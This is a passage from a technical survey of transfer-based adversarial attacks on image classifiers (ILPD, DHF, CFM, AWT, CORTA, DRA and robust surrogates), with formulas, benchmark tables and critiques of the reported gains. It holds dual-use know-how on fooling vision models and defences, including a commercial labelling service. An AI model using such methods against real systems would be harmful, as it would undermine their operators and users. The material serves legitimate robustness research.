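Li and colleagues measured this mismatch on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. After the first few iterations of I-FGSM, the pixel gradients of surrogate and victim drifted apart. Transfer improved greatly when they used the victim's class probabilities to compute the surrogate's gradient, and also when they used the victim's pattern of active and inactive units. The probabilities mattered more in early iterations, and the activation pattern slightly more by the end. ILPD kept the two networks' gradients better aligned than I-FGSM did, especially after the first 20 iterations, and its success rate was 4 points higher at iteration 100.

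### How much of ILPD depends on the layer

The main ImageNet test used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, I-FGSM as the back-end, a budget of 8/255 and 100 iterations. The table gives the average success rate over 13 victims, five of which are not convolutional networks, and the individual rates for three of the 13.

| Attack | Average of 13 | ResNet-152 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.4 | 18.9 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
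| NAA | 46.4 | 58.8 | 19.9 | 9.9 |
| I-FGSM with DIM | 46.9 | 47.2 | 29.8 | 12.8 |
| ILA++ | 47.0 | 55.6 | 30.3 | 13.8 |
| ILPD | 57.1 | 69.9 | 44.5 | 20.4 |

ILPD leads ILA++ by 10 points on average, and by 4 points on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19 as the surrogate. DIM, a simple augmentation method, matches ILA++ and NAA, so beating those two attacks is weaker evidence for ILPD than it seems. But ILPD keeps much of its advantage when combined with DIM. On ConvNeXt-B, it adds 35 points to plain I-FGSM and 24 points to I-FGSM with DIM. It helps little against a robust ResNet-50, where its success rate is 11.4%, compared with 9.1% for I-FGSM.

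The choice of layer matters less than the method's name suggests. Any of the first eleven mixing points in ResNet-50 gave an average above 53%. Mixing right after the network's first stage gave 53.1%, which beats every rival and keeps about 31 of the 35 points that ILPD gained over I-FGSM. Mixing that early is close to mixing the images themselves. In pixel space, the attack would compute its gradient at $x + (x_t - x)/\gamma$, an image with a tenth of the perturbation. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from computing the gradient where the network is less deceived, whatever the mixing depth.

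Noise may also account for part of the gain. Li and colleagues used versions of ILA++ and NAA that apply random transformations to the clean image, so for fairness they added new Gaussian noise to ILPD's clean image at every iteration. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, larger than the perturbation budget of 0.031. With $\gamma = 10$, the upper layers therefore receive mostly features of the noisy clean image. Over 100 steps, the attack sums gradients computed with different noise, much as FIA averages gradients over masked copies. Li and colleagues' test of different $\gamma$ values can't separate the two influences, because a larger $\gamma$ also gives the noise more weight.

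As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the upper gradient becomes the gradient at the clean features. According to Li and colleagues' analysis, ILA, ILA++ and NAA also approximately use this gradient. ILPD thus lies between I-FGSM and these attacks, and $\gamma$ determines how close it is to each. The best $\gamma$ was at the edge of the tested range on ImageNet but about 3.3 on CIFAR-10. Both results come from the same victim models as the headline figures, which gives ILPD some of the hidden advantage that FIA had. Still, every tested $\gamma$ above 1 improved on the baseline.

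### DHF and FAUG: random changes to the features

ILPD uses the same mixing ratio throughout. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability*, instead draw it at random. Their attack, DHF, applies two changes to the last layers of the surrogate. It first mixes in the same image's clean features:

$$z' = (1-\eta)\, z^{adv} + \eta\, z^{clean}, \qquad \eta \sim U(0, \eta_{max})$$

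It then picks a random fraction of the features and replaces each with the mean. The idea is that late layers are redundant, so a network can lose some of their features and still classify well. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues masked half the features in the last sixth of ResNet-101's layers, accuracy was still 60%. If the network doesn't need all of those features, an attack shouldn't depend on any particular ones.

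Ghost Networks also perturb the surrogate at each step, but they do so throughout its layers and without using clean features. The following averages cover nine models and three surrogates.

| Method | With MI-FGSM | With DIM |
|---|---|---|
| Original surrogate | 45.2 | 53.4 |
| ILA | 48.4 | 58.7 |
| Ghost Networks | 57.7 | 70.5 |
| DHF | 61.1 | 74.4 |

DHF beats Ghost Networks by 3 to 4 points. The gains of both methods are larger with DIM's resizing than without it, whereas FIA's gain over MI-FGSM shrank under augmentation. This suggests that disturbing the surrogate's inner layers corrects different faults than disturbing its input, at least for these surrogates.

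FAUG, introduced by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*, is simpler still. It adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to the output of one shallow layer and otherwise runs MI-FGSM. Generating the noise takes almost no compute, and each step still takes one gradient. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, average success on seven unseen models rose from 55.6% to 61.6%. With VGG-19 it rose from 44.1% to 55.1%, but with ViT-B/16 only from 45.2% to 47.9%.

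Wang, Yao and colleagues also report that FAUG beats DIM by 7 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. However, they ran DIM at a software toolbox's default settings, which probably made it a weak baseline. Their DIM did slightly worse than MI-FGSM, whereas in the 2026 benchmark MI-FGSM improved considerably when DIM was added. The comparison with MI-FGSM is more informative, although they chose the noise strength separately for each surrogate by a grid search.

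DHF alters late layers, FAUG alters an early one, and ILPD works almost anywhere in the first half or more of the network. Feature importance attacks, by contrast, clearly transferred best when they used middle layers. The choice of layer seems to matter less for methods that keep the classification loss and only disturb the forward pass, perhaps because the layers above the disturbance still determine which features matter.

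### Clean Feature Mixup and targeted attacks

A targeted attack must make the victim model predict one chosen label, but it can easily succeed on the surrogate by exaggerating a few features that the victim doesn't use. In *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023) try to prevent this by making the perturbation compete with others, which would pull the image back to its true class or towards a different wrong class. Optimising these competing perturbations would require computing more gradients, so Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) imitates them with features saved from clean images.

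The attack processes a batch of $B$ images together. It first runs the clean images through the surrogate and stores their features at the deeper convolutional layers and at every fully connected layer. Then, at each step, each of these layers is active with probability $p$, and an active layer replaces the features $z_i$ of image $i$ with

$$z'_i = (1-\alpha_i) \odot z_i + \alpha_i \odot z^{clean}_{s_i}$$

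The index $s_i$ comes from a random shuffle of the batch, so the stored features may belong to another image or to image $i$ itself. Each channel has its own ratio, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.75. Byun and colleagues set $p$ to 0.1 on ImageNet, because mixing in all layers at once would overwhelm the useful information.

In the backward pass, an active layer multiplies each channel's gradient by $1-\alpha$, so a channel with a ratio of 0.7 passes on 30% of its gradient in that step. The layers above also compute their gradient at the mixed features, as in ILPD. A perturbation that depends on one channel makes uneven progress because that channel is sometimes heavily damped and sometimes mixed with features from another class. Spreading the attack over many channels makes it less vulnerable to any single random draw.

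The experiments used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 iterations. Every attack maximised the target class's score and used momentum and TIM. All except ODI also used RDI, a variant of DIM. Admix adds faint copies of other images to the input, and ODI renders the image on the surface of random 3D objects. The averages in the table exclude the surrogate. Byun and colleagues' published averages include it, which inflates them badly when transfer is poor. For RDI from Inception-v3, the published average is 14.2%, but the average over the other nine models is 4.9%. The times are for attacks from ResNet-50.

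| Attack | From ResNet-50 | From Inception-v3 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDI | 44.0 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Admix with RDI | 53.5 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Variance tuning with RDI | 53.9 | 9.7 | 19.8 |
| SIM with RDI | 58.8 | 7.6 | 16.2 |
| ODI | 66.0 | 21.7 | 9.1 |
| CFM with RDI | 72.0 | 32.9 | 3.7 |

CFM adds 28 points to RDI in both cases and takes only 13% more time. Most competing methods use several times as much computation for a smaller gain, so extra computation can't explain CFM's advantage. Admix, the most similar method, mixes images instead of features, and the difference in results suggests that mixing works better inside the network than in the pixels. Transformers remained difficult to attack. CFM's targeted examples from ResNet-50 succeeded 46% of the time on LeViT, a transformer with convolutional parts, but only 4% of the time on a plain ViT, where ODI did slightly better.

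Byun and colleagues changed one part of CFM at a time, using a lightly adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten victims they chose for being hard to fool. The full method had an average success rate of 61.9%. Using one mixing ratio per image instead of one per channel lowered this to 61.0%, so the channel-wise randomness contributes little. Mixing in the other images' current adversarial features instead of clean ones gave 59.2%. Without the shuffle, each image was mixed only with its own clean features, and the rate fell to 55.7%, still well above Admix's 37.0%. This version without the shuffle is close to a randomised ILPD, so weakening the adversarial features may account for more of CFM's gain than the competition between target classes.

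CFM also worked against defences built to resist transfer. One such defence, DVERGE, trains several small networks to rely on different features so that attacks transfer less well between them. Against DVERGE on CIFAR-10, the targeted success rate was 14.9% for RDI, 31.3% for variance tuning and 59.3% for CFM.

### AWT: weights that adapt to the attack

Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT) changes the surrogate's weights instead of its features. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that methods like the Bayesian one need training data and flatten the loss only around clean images, even though the attack happens around adversarial ones. AWT flattens the loss around adversarial images and uses no data except the image under attack.

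Each step of the attack has two stages. The attacker first adds up the surrogate's loss on the current adversarial image and on the clean one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AWT}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_t), y) + \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)$$

and lowers it with the same kind of sharpness-aware update as the Bayesian method:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \beta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{AWT}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - r\, \nabla_{\hat\theta} \mathcal{L}_{AWT}(\hat\theta)$$

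Here $r$ is the learning rate. The attacker then computes an image gradient with the new weights and moves the image to raise the loss. After the last step, the attacker restores the original weights before starting on the next image.

The weight update trains the surrogate to classify the current adversarial image correctly, and the image update then has to fool the surrogate again. This is adversarial training on a single image. A perturbation that still fools the surrogate after these updates can't depend on a weakness that one small weight update removes.

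Chen and colleagues instead explain AWT through flatness. They argue that lowering the loss at $x_t$ should shrink the pixel gradient, because that loss is about the loss at $x_{t-1}$ plus a term that grows with the size of the gradient. But the update can also lower the loss at $x_{t-1}$, without flattening anything. They add that the sizes of the pixel gradient and the weight gradient have a correlation of 0.93 across images. Part of this correlation is expected, since both gradients contain the same factor, the predicted probabilities minus the true label. This factor is near zero for any image that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, whether or not the surrounding loss is flat in any other sense.

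AWT bases its image gradient on PGN, a 2023 attack that searches for flat regions by combining gradients from random points around the image. With 20 points and two gradients at each, a step takes 40 image gradients, plus two for the weights. The next table gives average success rates with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to nine transformers | ResNet-50 to four convolutional networks | ResNet-101 to nine transformers | ResNet-101 to four convolutional networks |
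|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 15.2 | 34.8 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
| PGN | 52.9 | 77.8 | 64.9 | 82.8 |
| AWT | 61.7 | 81.9 | 69.5 | 84.2 |

Most of AWT's gain over MI-FGSM comes from PGN's sampling. Weight tuning adds another 1 to 9 points. It requires only two gradients on top of PGN's 40, so AWT and PGN use nearly the same amount of computation.

Chen and colleagues also combined weight tuning with attacks that need less computation. It raised the average success rate over nine victim models from 39.2% to 44.0% for DIM, 28.3% to 34.7% for TIM, 45.2% to 54.4% for Admix and 35.3% to 51.1% for SIM. DIM and TIM compute one gradient per step, so weight tuning's two extra gradients triple their computation. Their gains therefore don't show that weight tuning uses this computation better than, for example, averaging DIM over three random resizings. The gain for SIM is stronger evidence for weight tuning,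 because SIM already computes several gradients per step and two more add proportionally less computation.

Another drawback of AWT is that it tunes the weights separately for each image, whereas LGV trains them only once. An attacker who processes images in batches must keep a copy of the weights for each image or settle for weights tuned to the whole batch. The original experiments on ILPD, CFM and AWT used different budgets, goals and back-ends, so their reported gains can't be ranked against one another. The 2026 benchmark makes a comparison possible by running all three in one setting.

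### Whether stability under weight noise predicts transfer

Chen and colleagues proposed a way to judge an adversarial example's transferability without using the victim model. They add random noise to the surrogate's weights and measure how much its output on the example changes. If the victim resembles a noisy copy of the surrogate, examples that change the output less should transfer better.

For 100 examples made on ResNet-50, this score correlated negatively with the damage to VGG-16's confidence in the true class (−0.64), as predicted. The score was less reliable for comparing attacks. AWT had the lowest score, but at the smallest noise level PGN scored higher than MI-FGSM (0.224 against 0.193), even though PGN fooled ViT-B/16 49% of the time and MI-FGSM only 12%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to using only ten noise draws. A simpler possibility is that random noise around one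 ResNet-50 is a poor imitation of a different architecture.

CORTA makes this same kind of stability part of the attack's objective, so the weak agreement between score and transfer bears on it directly.

### CORTA: an objective over plausible victims

*Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li et al., 2025) attributes failed transfer to differences between models in their decision boundaries and in the internal features they produce for the same image. CORTA (consensus-robust transfer attack) simulates the boundary differences by perturbing the surrogate's weights, and the feature differences by mixing clean activations into adversarial ones. It then looks for one untargeted perturbation that works across all the plausible victims created this way.

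The paper's abstracts state the objective in words, as distributionally robust optimisation. In symbols, it would be roughly

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \min_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{(\Delta, \lambda) \sim Q}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(h_{\theta+\Delta}\left((1-\lambda)\, g_{\theta+\Delta}(x^{adv}) + \lambda\, g_{\theta+\Delta}(x)\right), y\right)\right]$$

$\Delta$ is a change to the weights, $\lambda$ is the share of clean features, and $Q$ is a probability distribution over both. The inner minimum selects the distribution in the set $\mathcal{U}$ that is worst for the attacker. LGV and the Bayesian method instead maximise an average over a fixed collection of models.

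Suppose there are three plausible victims. One adversarial image gives losses of 6, 6 and 0.2 on them, and another gives 2 on each. The first image has the higher average loss, 4.1 against 2, but its loss of 0.2 means that the third victim still gives the true label a probability of 82%. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution that puts at most half the probability on any one victim, the first image's worst expected loss is 3.1, which is still higher than the second's 2. If the limit is nine-tenths, the first image's worst expected loss falls to 0.78, and the second image is the better choice. A larger $\mathcal{U}$ therefore makes the attack more cautious.

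Solving this exactly would require searching for the worst model at every step. Li, Li and colleagues instead use two approximations, one for the weights and one for the features.

### The penalty on sensitivity to the weights

For the weights, CORTA penalises the squared Frobenius norm of $J_\theta$, the Jacobian of the logits (class scores) with respect to the weights. $J_\theta$ has one row per logit and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which that logit changes with that weight. The squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries.

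This number has a direct meaning. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the logits change by about $J_\theta\Delta$. If every entry of $\Delta$ is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the products of different entries average to zero, and only the squares remain:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z(\theta+\Delta) - z(\theta)\|^2 \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta^\top J_\theta^\top J_\theta \Delta\right] = \sigma^2\, \mathrm{tr}(J_\theta^\top J_\theta) = \sigma^2 \|J_\theta\|_F^2$$

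The penalty thus measures the expected squared change in the logits under weight noise without sampling any noise. It is close to a formula for the score that Chen and colleagues estimated from ten samples.

The final layer of a classifier illustrates the effect of the penalty. Let that layer compute $z = Wa$, where $a$ is its input feature vector and $z$ contains $K$ logits. Logit $k$ depends only on row $k$ of $W$, and its derivative with respect to the $j$-th weight in that row is $a_j$. The squared derivatives for each row therefore sum to $\|a\|^2$, and the total over all rows is $K\|a\|^2$. With $a = (3, 4)$ and two logits, the total is 2 × 25 = 50, so weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the logits by an expected squared distance of 0.5.

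The final layer's share of the penalty therefore depends only on the length of the feature vector $a$, and is smaller for adversarial images with shorter vectors. Shortening $a$ also shrinks the logits, including the lead of the wrong class over the true one, so the attack has to balance a small penalty against a large lead. Robustness depends on the lead relative to the length. To cancel a lead of $m$, the weights in the final layer must move by at least $m/(\sqrt{2}\,\|a\|)$. With $m = 4$ and the same $a$, that distance is 0.57, and every final layer closer than this to the surrogate's also scores the wrong class above the true one.

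The full Jacobian gives a similar guarantee for all the weights, as long as the linear approximation holds. No weight change of length $\rho$ can reduce the lead by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\|J_\theta\|_F$. The bound is conservative because the Frobenius norm counts every logit, while the lead depends on only two. For the final layer alone, it overstates the largest possible reduction by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, which is 10 on CIFAR-100 and about 32 on ImageNet. The conference abstract mentions a certified lower bound that links CORTA's approximations to its robust objective, but not how tight it is.

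Computing the penalty exactly would also be slow, since the Jacobian takes one backward pass per logit. A standard shortcut is to draw a random vector $v$ of independent +1s and −1s, because the expected value of $\|J_\theta^\top v\|^2$ equals $\|J_\theta\|_F^2$ and each draw takes only one backward pass. The attacker must then differentiate this estimate with respect to the pixels, which involves second derivatives. Chen and colleagues chose their sharpness-aware update to avoid this extra computation. Li, Li and colleagues describe CORTA as lightweight and its approximations as first-order, but they don't explain in the abstracts how they compute the penalty's gradient.

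### The blended features

For the features, CORTA uses random sampling. It draws several blending ratios $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_S$ and averages the loss over them:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(h\left((1-\lambda_s)\, g(x^{adv}) + \lambda_s\, g(x)\right), y\right)$$

A single draw fixed at $\lambda = 0.9$ would give ILPD with $\gamma = 10$, and DHF also draws its ratio at random. CORTA adds the weight penalty and the common objective to these attacks. Each extra draw requires another pass through the upper layers, so the number of draws affects how fair a comparison is, but the abstracts do not give this number.

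It may seem redundant to disturb both features and weights, since blending has the same effect on a given image as a particular change to the next layer's weights. If that layer receives features $a$ from the adversarial image and $a_0$ from the clean one, then

$$W\left((1-\lambda)a + \lambda a_0\right) = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\lambda\, W(a_0 - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

But Gaussian noise hardly ever produces this change, because in a layer with a million weights, only about a thousandth of the noise's length typically lies along any given direction. Moving the weights along $\Delta W$ undoes the attack, and blending tests this direction every time. The two disturbances therefore complement each other, even though a large enough set of weight changes would include both.

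### The 19.1-point gain

The conference abstract reports a gain of 19.1 percentage points in transfer success over the best earlier method, using a single surrogate. Another abstract of the same paper, hosted by Microsoft with the authors in a different order (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), gives this figure as an example for one pair of models on CIFAR-100, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and the transformer Swin-B as the victim. The figure is therefore probably not the average gain, and may be among the largest.

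Neither abstract identifies the "strongest" baseline or gives the two success rates, so the reported gain could be a rise from 20% to 39% or from 75% to 94%. The abstracts also omit the perturbation budget, the back-end, the number of gradients per step, and whether the comparison included ILPD, DHF or AWT, the attacks most similar to CORTA's parts. The claim that CORTA beats ensemble attacks is equally hard to assess without knowing which models were in the ensembles. The abstracts don't report how CORTA performs with only the penalty or only the blending, which matters because blending alone accounts for large gains in ILPD.

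An attack's lead on one surrogate-victim pair can differ a lot from its average lead. ILPD beat ILA++ by an average of 10 points across 13 victims, but the lead ranged from 6 points on DenseNet-121 to 14 on ResNet-152. CORTA's lead over the best single-surrogate attack could be well below 19 points on most victims and still be substantial.

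## Surrogates retrained to be robust or better matched to the data

AWT trains the surrogate to resist the attack on the current image, then discards the new weights before the next image. An attacker can instead do this kind of training once, on ordinary training images, and use the resulting surrogate for every later attack.

### How adversarial training changes a surrogate

Adversarial training is a standard defence against adversarial examples. It minimises the loss on the worst perturbation of each training image:

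$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

Adversarial training usually uses PGD for its inner search. The training budget $\rho$ limits the size of the training perturbations and is separate from the budget $\epsilon$ of the later attack. A large $\rho$ makes a model hard to fool, while a small $\rho$ adds little protection but may make the model a much better surrogate.

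Adversarial training may improve transfer because it stops the surrogate from relying on weak patterns. Suppose one pixel is 0.02 brighter on average in cat pictures than in others. Ordinary training gives the pixel some weight because it improves accuracy slightly. If the attack used during adversarial training can change each pixel by 0.05, it can reverse this difference, so a linear model does best to ignore the pixel. An attack on the resulting surrogate would then use less of its perturbation budget on the surrogate-specific patterns that FIA also tries to avoid.

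Transfer can rise and then fall as the surrogate becomes more robust. In the earlier toy case, the surrogate had weights (2, −0.3, 0.5) and the victim (1, 0.5, 1). If mild adversarial training removed only the surrogate's weight of −0.3, the attack would no longer change the second pixel and would lower the victim's margin by 0.2 instead of 0.15, just enough to fool the victim. If stronger training also removed the weight of 0.5, the attack would change only the first pixel and lower the victim's margin by 0.1.

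### The peak at slight robustness

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, looked for this peak using ten ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. The training budgets, which limit a perturbation's length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes), were 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Changing every pixel value of a 224 × 224 image by 16/255 gives a length of about 24, which is over 200 times the longest perturbation used to train the network with a budget of 0.1.

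The targeted attacks used 1,000 images, each with a random target class, and ran for 300 iterations with a perturbation limit of 16/255, using momentum, DIM and TIM. The table gives success rates for three of the surrogates and two losses. The logit loss raises the target class's score directly. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions.

| Victim | Logit loss, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 | Cross-entropy, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
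|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 69.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 58.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 40.5 | 78.8 | 69.9 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 19.9 |

With the logit loss, success peaked at a training budget near 0.1 for every convolutional victim and at a higher budget for the transformers. The best budget also depends on the loss, since with cross-entropy a budget of 1 beat 0.1 on eight of the ten victims. An attacker can't find the best budget without access to the victim, but doesn't need the exact value. At a budget of 1, about ten times the best value for convolutional networks, the logit attack still worked better than it did with an ordinary surrogate on eight of the ten victims.

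Targeted examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 did not transfer to networks adversarially trained at a budget of 3, but success against these networks rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. The best surrogate therefore depends on whether the victim has a defence.

Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to shared features. They altered 990 images until the surrogate's last inner layer responded to each as it did to one of ten other images. They then measured how similar the victim's features were for the altered image and its target. With ViT as the victim, the cosine similarity was 0.07 with the ordinary surrogate, 0.21 with training budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, and 0.09 with a budget of 5. Slightly robust networks seem to use features that many other networks also use, while very robust networks don't use some of the features that ordinary victims rely on. But this test is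 also a transfer attack, with features as the target instead of a class. Anything that makes a surrogate's gradients more useful would improve both kinds of attack, so the matching peaks don't establish that shared features are the cause.

RFA, one of the attacks in the 2023 benchmark, uses such surrogates. It replaces the ordinary network with one trained with a small $\rho$ and needs no new attack algorithm.

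### Smoother gradients that point elsewhere

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the peak by two properties, smoothness and gradient similarity, which adversarial training pushes in opposite directions. They measure smoothness by the largest curvature $\sigma$ of the loss as the image changes. With lower curvature, a gradient stays accurate over a longer distance. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the pixel gradients of surrogate and victim. They derive a lower bound on transfer that improves with both properties.

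Adversarial training lowers curvature because of the term it adds to the ordinary loss. If the clean image is at a local minimum of the loss, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y) - \mathcal{L}(f(x), y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\rho^2$$

Doubling the training budget quadruples the penalty on the same curvature. In the experiments, curvature fell steeply at small budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity kept falling. Transfer therefore improved only until further smoothing no longer made up for the loss of similarity.

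Zhang and colleagues suggest that similarity falls because perturbed training images lie outside the distribution of natural images the victim learned from. They tested this by changing the training data in other ways. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels, greatly reduced both gradient similarity and transfer. Researchers often use such augmentation to raise accuracy, so the most accurate downloadable weights may be poor surrogates.

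The next table gives the success of untargeted PGD on VGG-16, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The gradient penalty adds the length of the loss's pixel gradient to the training loss. SAM is the sharpness-aware training that the Bayesian method uses, and the last row combines SAM with a similar penalty on the gradients of the class scores.

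| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNette, 4/255 | ImageNette, 8/255 | ImageNette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.3 | 71.4 | 11.2 | 28.7 | 61.7 |
| Strong CutMix | 10.8 | 15.7 | 5.5 | 8.9 | 19.3 |
| Adversarial | 50.3 | 82.7 | 14.7 | 52.1 | 96.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 55.6 | 93.2 | 21.0 | 62.5 | 94.7 |
| SAM | 64.3 | 94.1 | 22.8 | 58.7 | 91.4 |
| SAM with score penalty | 70.1 | 96.6 | 32.7 | 76.6 | 96.7 |

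On ImageNette, adversarially training the surrogate raises attack success by 3.5 points at a budget of 4/255 and by 34.8 points at 16/255. The gain is probably larger at 16/255 because a longer attack path benefits more from gradients that stay accurate. At small budgets, the surrogate's loss of similarity to the target model can outweigh this benefit. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, adversarial training lowered success on DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 65.3%.

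Smoothness alone doesn't determine the ranking either. The gradient penalty produces smoother models than SAM, but SAM transferred better in nearly every CIFAR-10 comparison and worse in most ImageNette comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared gradients between differently trained copies of the same architecture and found that SAM models' gradients aligned better with those of every other kind of model than ordinary models' gradients did. The Bayesian surrogates may therefore transfer well partly because their gradients are more similar to those of other models, not only because they are flatter.

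### DRA: following the density of the data

If training on unnatural images pulls the surrogate's gradient away from the victim's, an attacker might do better by aligning that gradient with the natural data distribution. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) do this with the distribution-relevant attack (DRA) in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*. They assume that different models correctly classify images like those in their training data but are unreliable on images outside that distribution. An untargeted attack should therefore move an image to where its own class has low density, and a targeted attack should move it to where the target class has high density.

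The ideal direction is the gradient of $\log p_D(x|y)$, where $p_D(x|y)$ is the density of images of class $y$. An ordinary attack follows the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y|x)$, the surrogate's log-probability for the label. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate to reduce the squared distance between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x) - \nabla_x \log p_D(x|y)\|^2$$

Nobody knows $p_D$, but a technique from generative modelling called score matching removes it. Expanding the square leaves one term that doesn't depend on the weights and one product that involves the unknown gradient. Integration by parts turns that product into a second derivative of the model's own output, which gives the loss

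$$\mathcal{L}_{DCG} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x)\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{tr}\left(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y|x)\right)\right]$$

The trace is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each pixel. Zhu and colleagues estimate it with one random vector per image, then fine-tune by minimising $\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{DCG}$, with $\lambda = 6$.

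A one-pixel example shows that this works even when the density is unknown. Suppose that for one class the pixel's value is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance 4, so the true gradient is $-(x-m)/4$. If the model's gradient is $-a(x-m)$, the squared gradient averages $4a^2$ and the second derivative is $-a$. The loss is $4a^2 - 2a$, which is lowest at $a = 1/4$, which matches the true gradient.

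For a classifier, though, the target is an odd one. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x \log p_D(x|y) = \nabla_x \log p_D(y|x) + \nabla_x \log p_D(x)$$

A classifier with perfectly accurate probabilities would match only the first term on the right. The new loss also trains the classifier to represent which images are likely, so this loss conflicts with the classification loss. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning lowers the surrogate's test accuracy while greatly improving transfer.

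The table gives their untargeted success rates from ResNet-50 at 16/255. All the attacks except DRA use the ordinary network.

| Attack | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.0 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 64.9 | 39.1 | 37.4 | 13.3 |
| ILA | 83.6 | 49.9 | 48.3 | 11.3 |
| DRA with PGD | 98.3 | 95.6 | 92.7 | 58.5 |

On Inception-v3, DRA had a targeted success rate of 75.9%, compared with 15.5% for the logit loss and 46.5% for TTP, which trains a separate image generator for each target class. On the most robust of the lightly adversarially trained ResNet-50s that Zhu and colleagues tried, DRA's untargeted success rate was 63.2%, compared with 2.9% for PGD. On Google's commercial image-labelling service, DRA succeeded on 86.6% of 500 images, compared with 50.6% for PGD.

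These gains are very large, but none of the rivals in the untargeted comparison retrained its surrogate. The comparison shows how much retraining can help, but gives little evidence on whether matching the density is the best way to retrain. The first term of $\mathcal{L}_{DCG}$ is a squared version of the gradient penalty that Zhang and colleagues tested. On ImageNette at 8/255, that penalty alone raised success on DenseNet-121 from 42.7% to 85.6% without using the data's density. Much of DRA's gain could therefore come from penalizing the gradient.

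Zhu and colleagues support their density explanation with two results. An automatic detector rated DRA's examples as further outside the training distribution than PGD's, and perturbations that DRA computed on different surrogates resembled one another more closely. The second result follows from the density explanation because the density is the same for every surrogate, but it would also follow from any training that makes gradients more alike.

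Almost all of DRA's computation happens before the attack, during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 took eight hours per epoch on one V100 GPU, or 160 hours for 20 epochs. The attack then takes as long as PGD. The 2023 and 2026 benchmarks rank DRA in opposite ways, so its advantage seems to depend heavily on the setting.

### Conflicting results on robust surrogates

Recent papers disagree about whether a robust model makes a better surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, conclude that it does. They trained 36 architectures adversarially on ImageNet and took ordinary weights for the same architectures from a public library. They tested transfer from four small architectures to eight larger ones, using the adversarially trained and ordinary versions of each. Their attack, MIG, averages pixel gradients along the same kind of dark-to-bright path as NAA and adds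 momentum.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tests nine attacks, including LGV, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It takes its defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and uses the least robust, the median and the most robust model for each dataset as defended surrogates.

The table gives the victims' average error rates. The rows at 16/255 come from Awad and colleagues. The others come from Fenaux and colleagues and use the median model as the defended surrogate.

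| Dataset and attack budget | Surrogate | Undefended victims | Defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16/255 | Ordinary | 67.1 | 51.9 |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | Defended | 73.4 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary | 57.4 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Defended | 32.4 | 32.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 77.4 | 14.8 |
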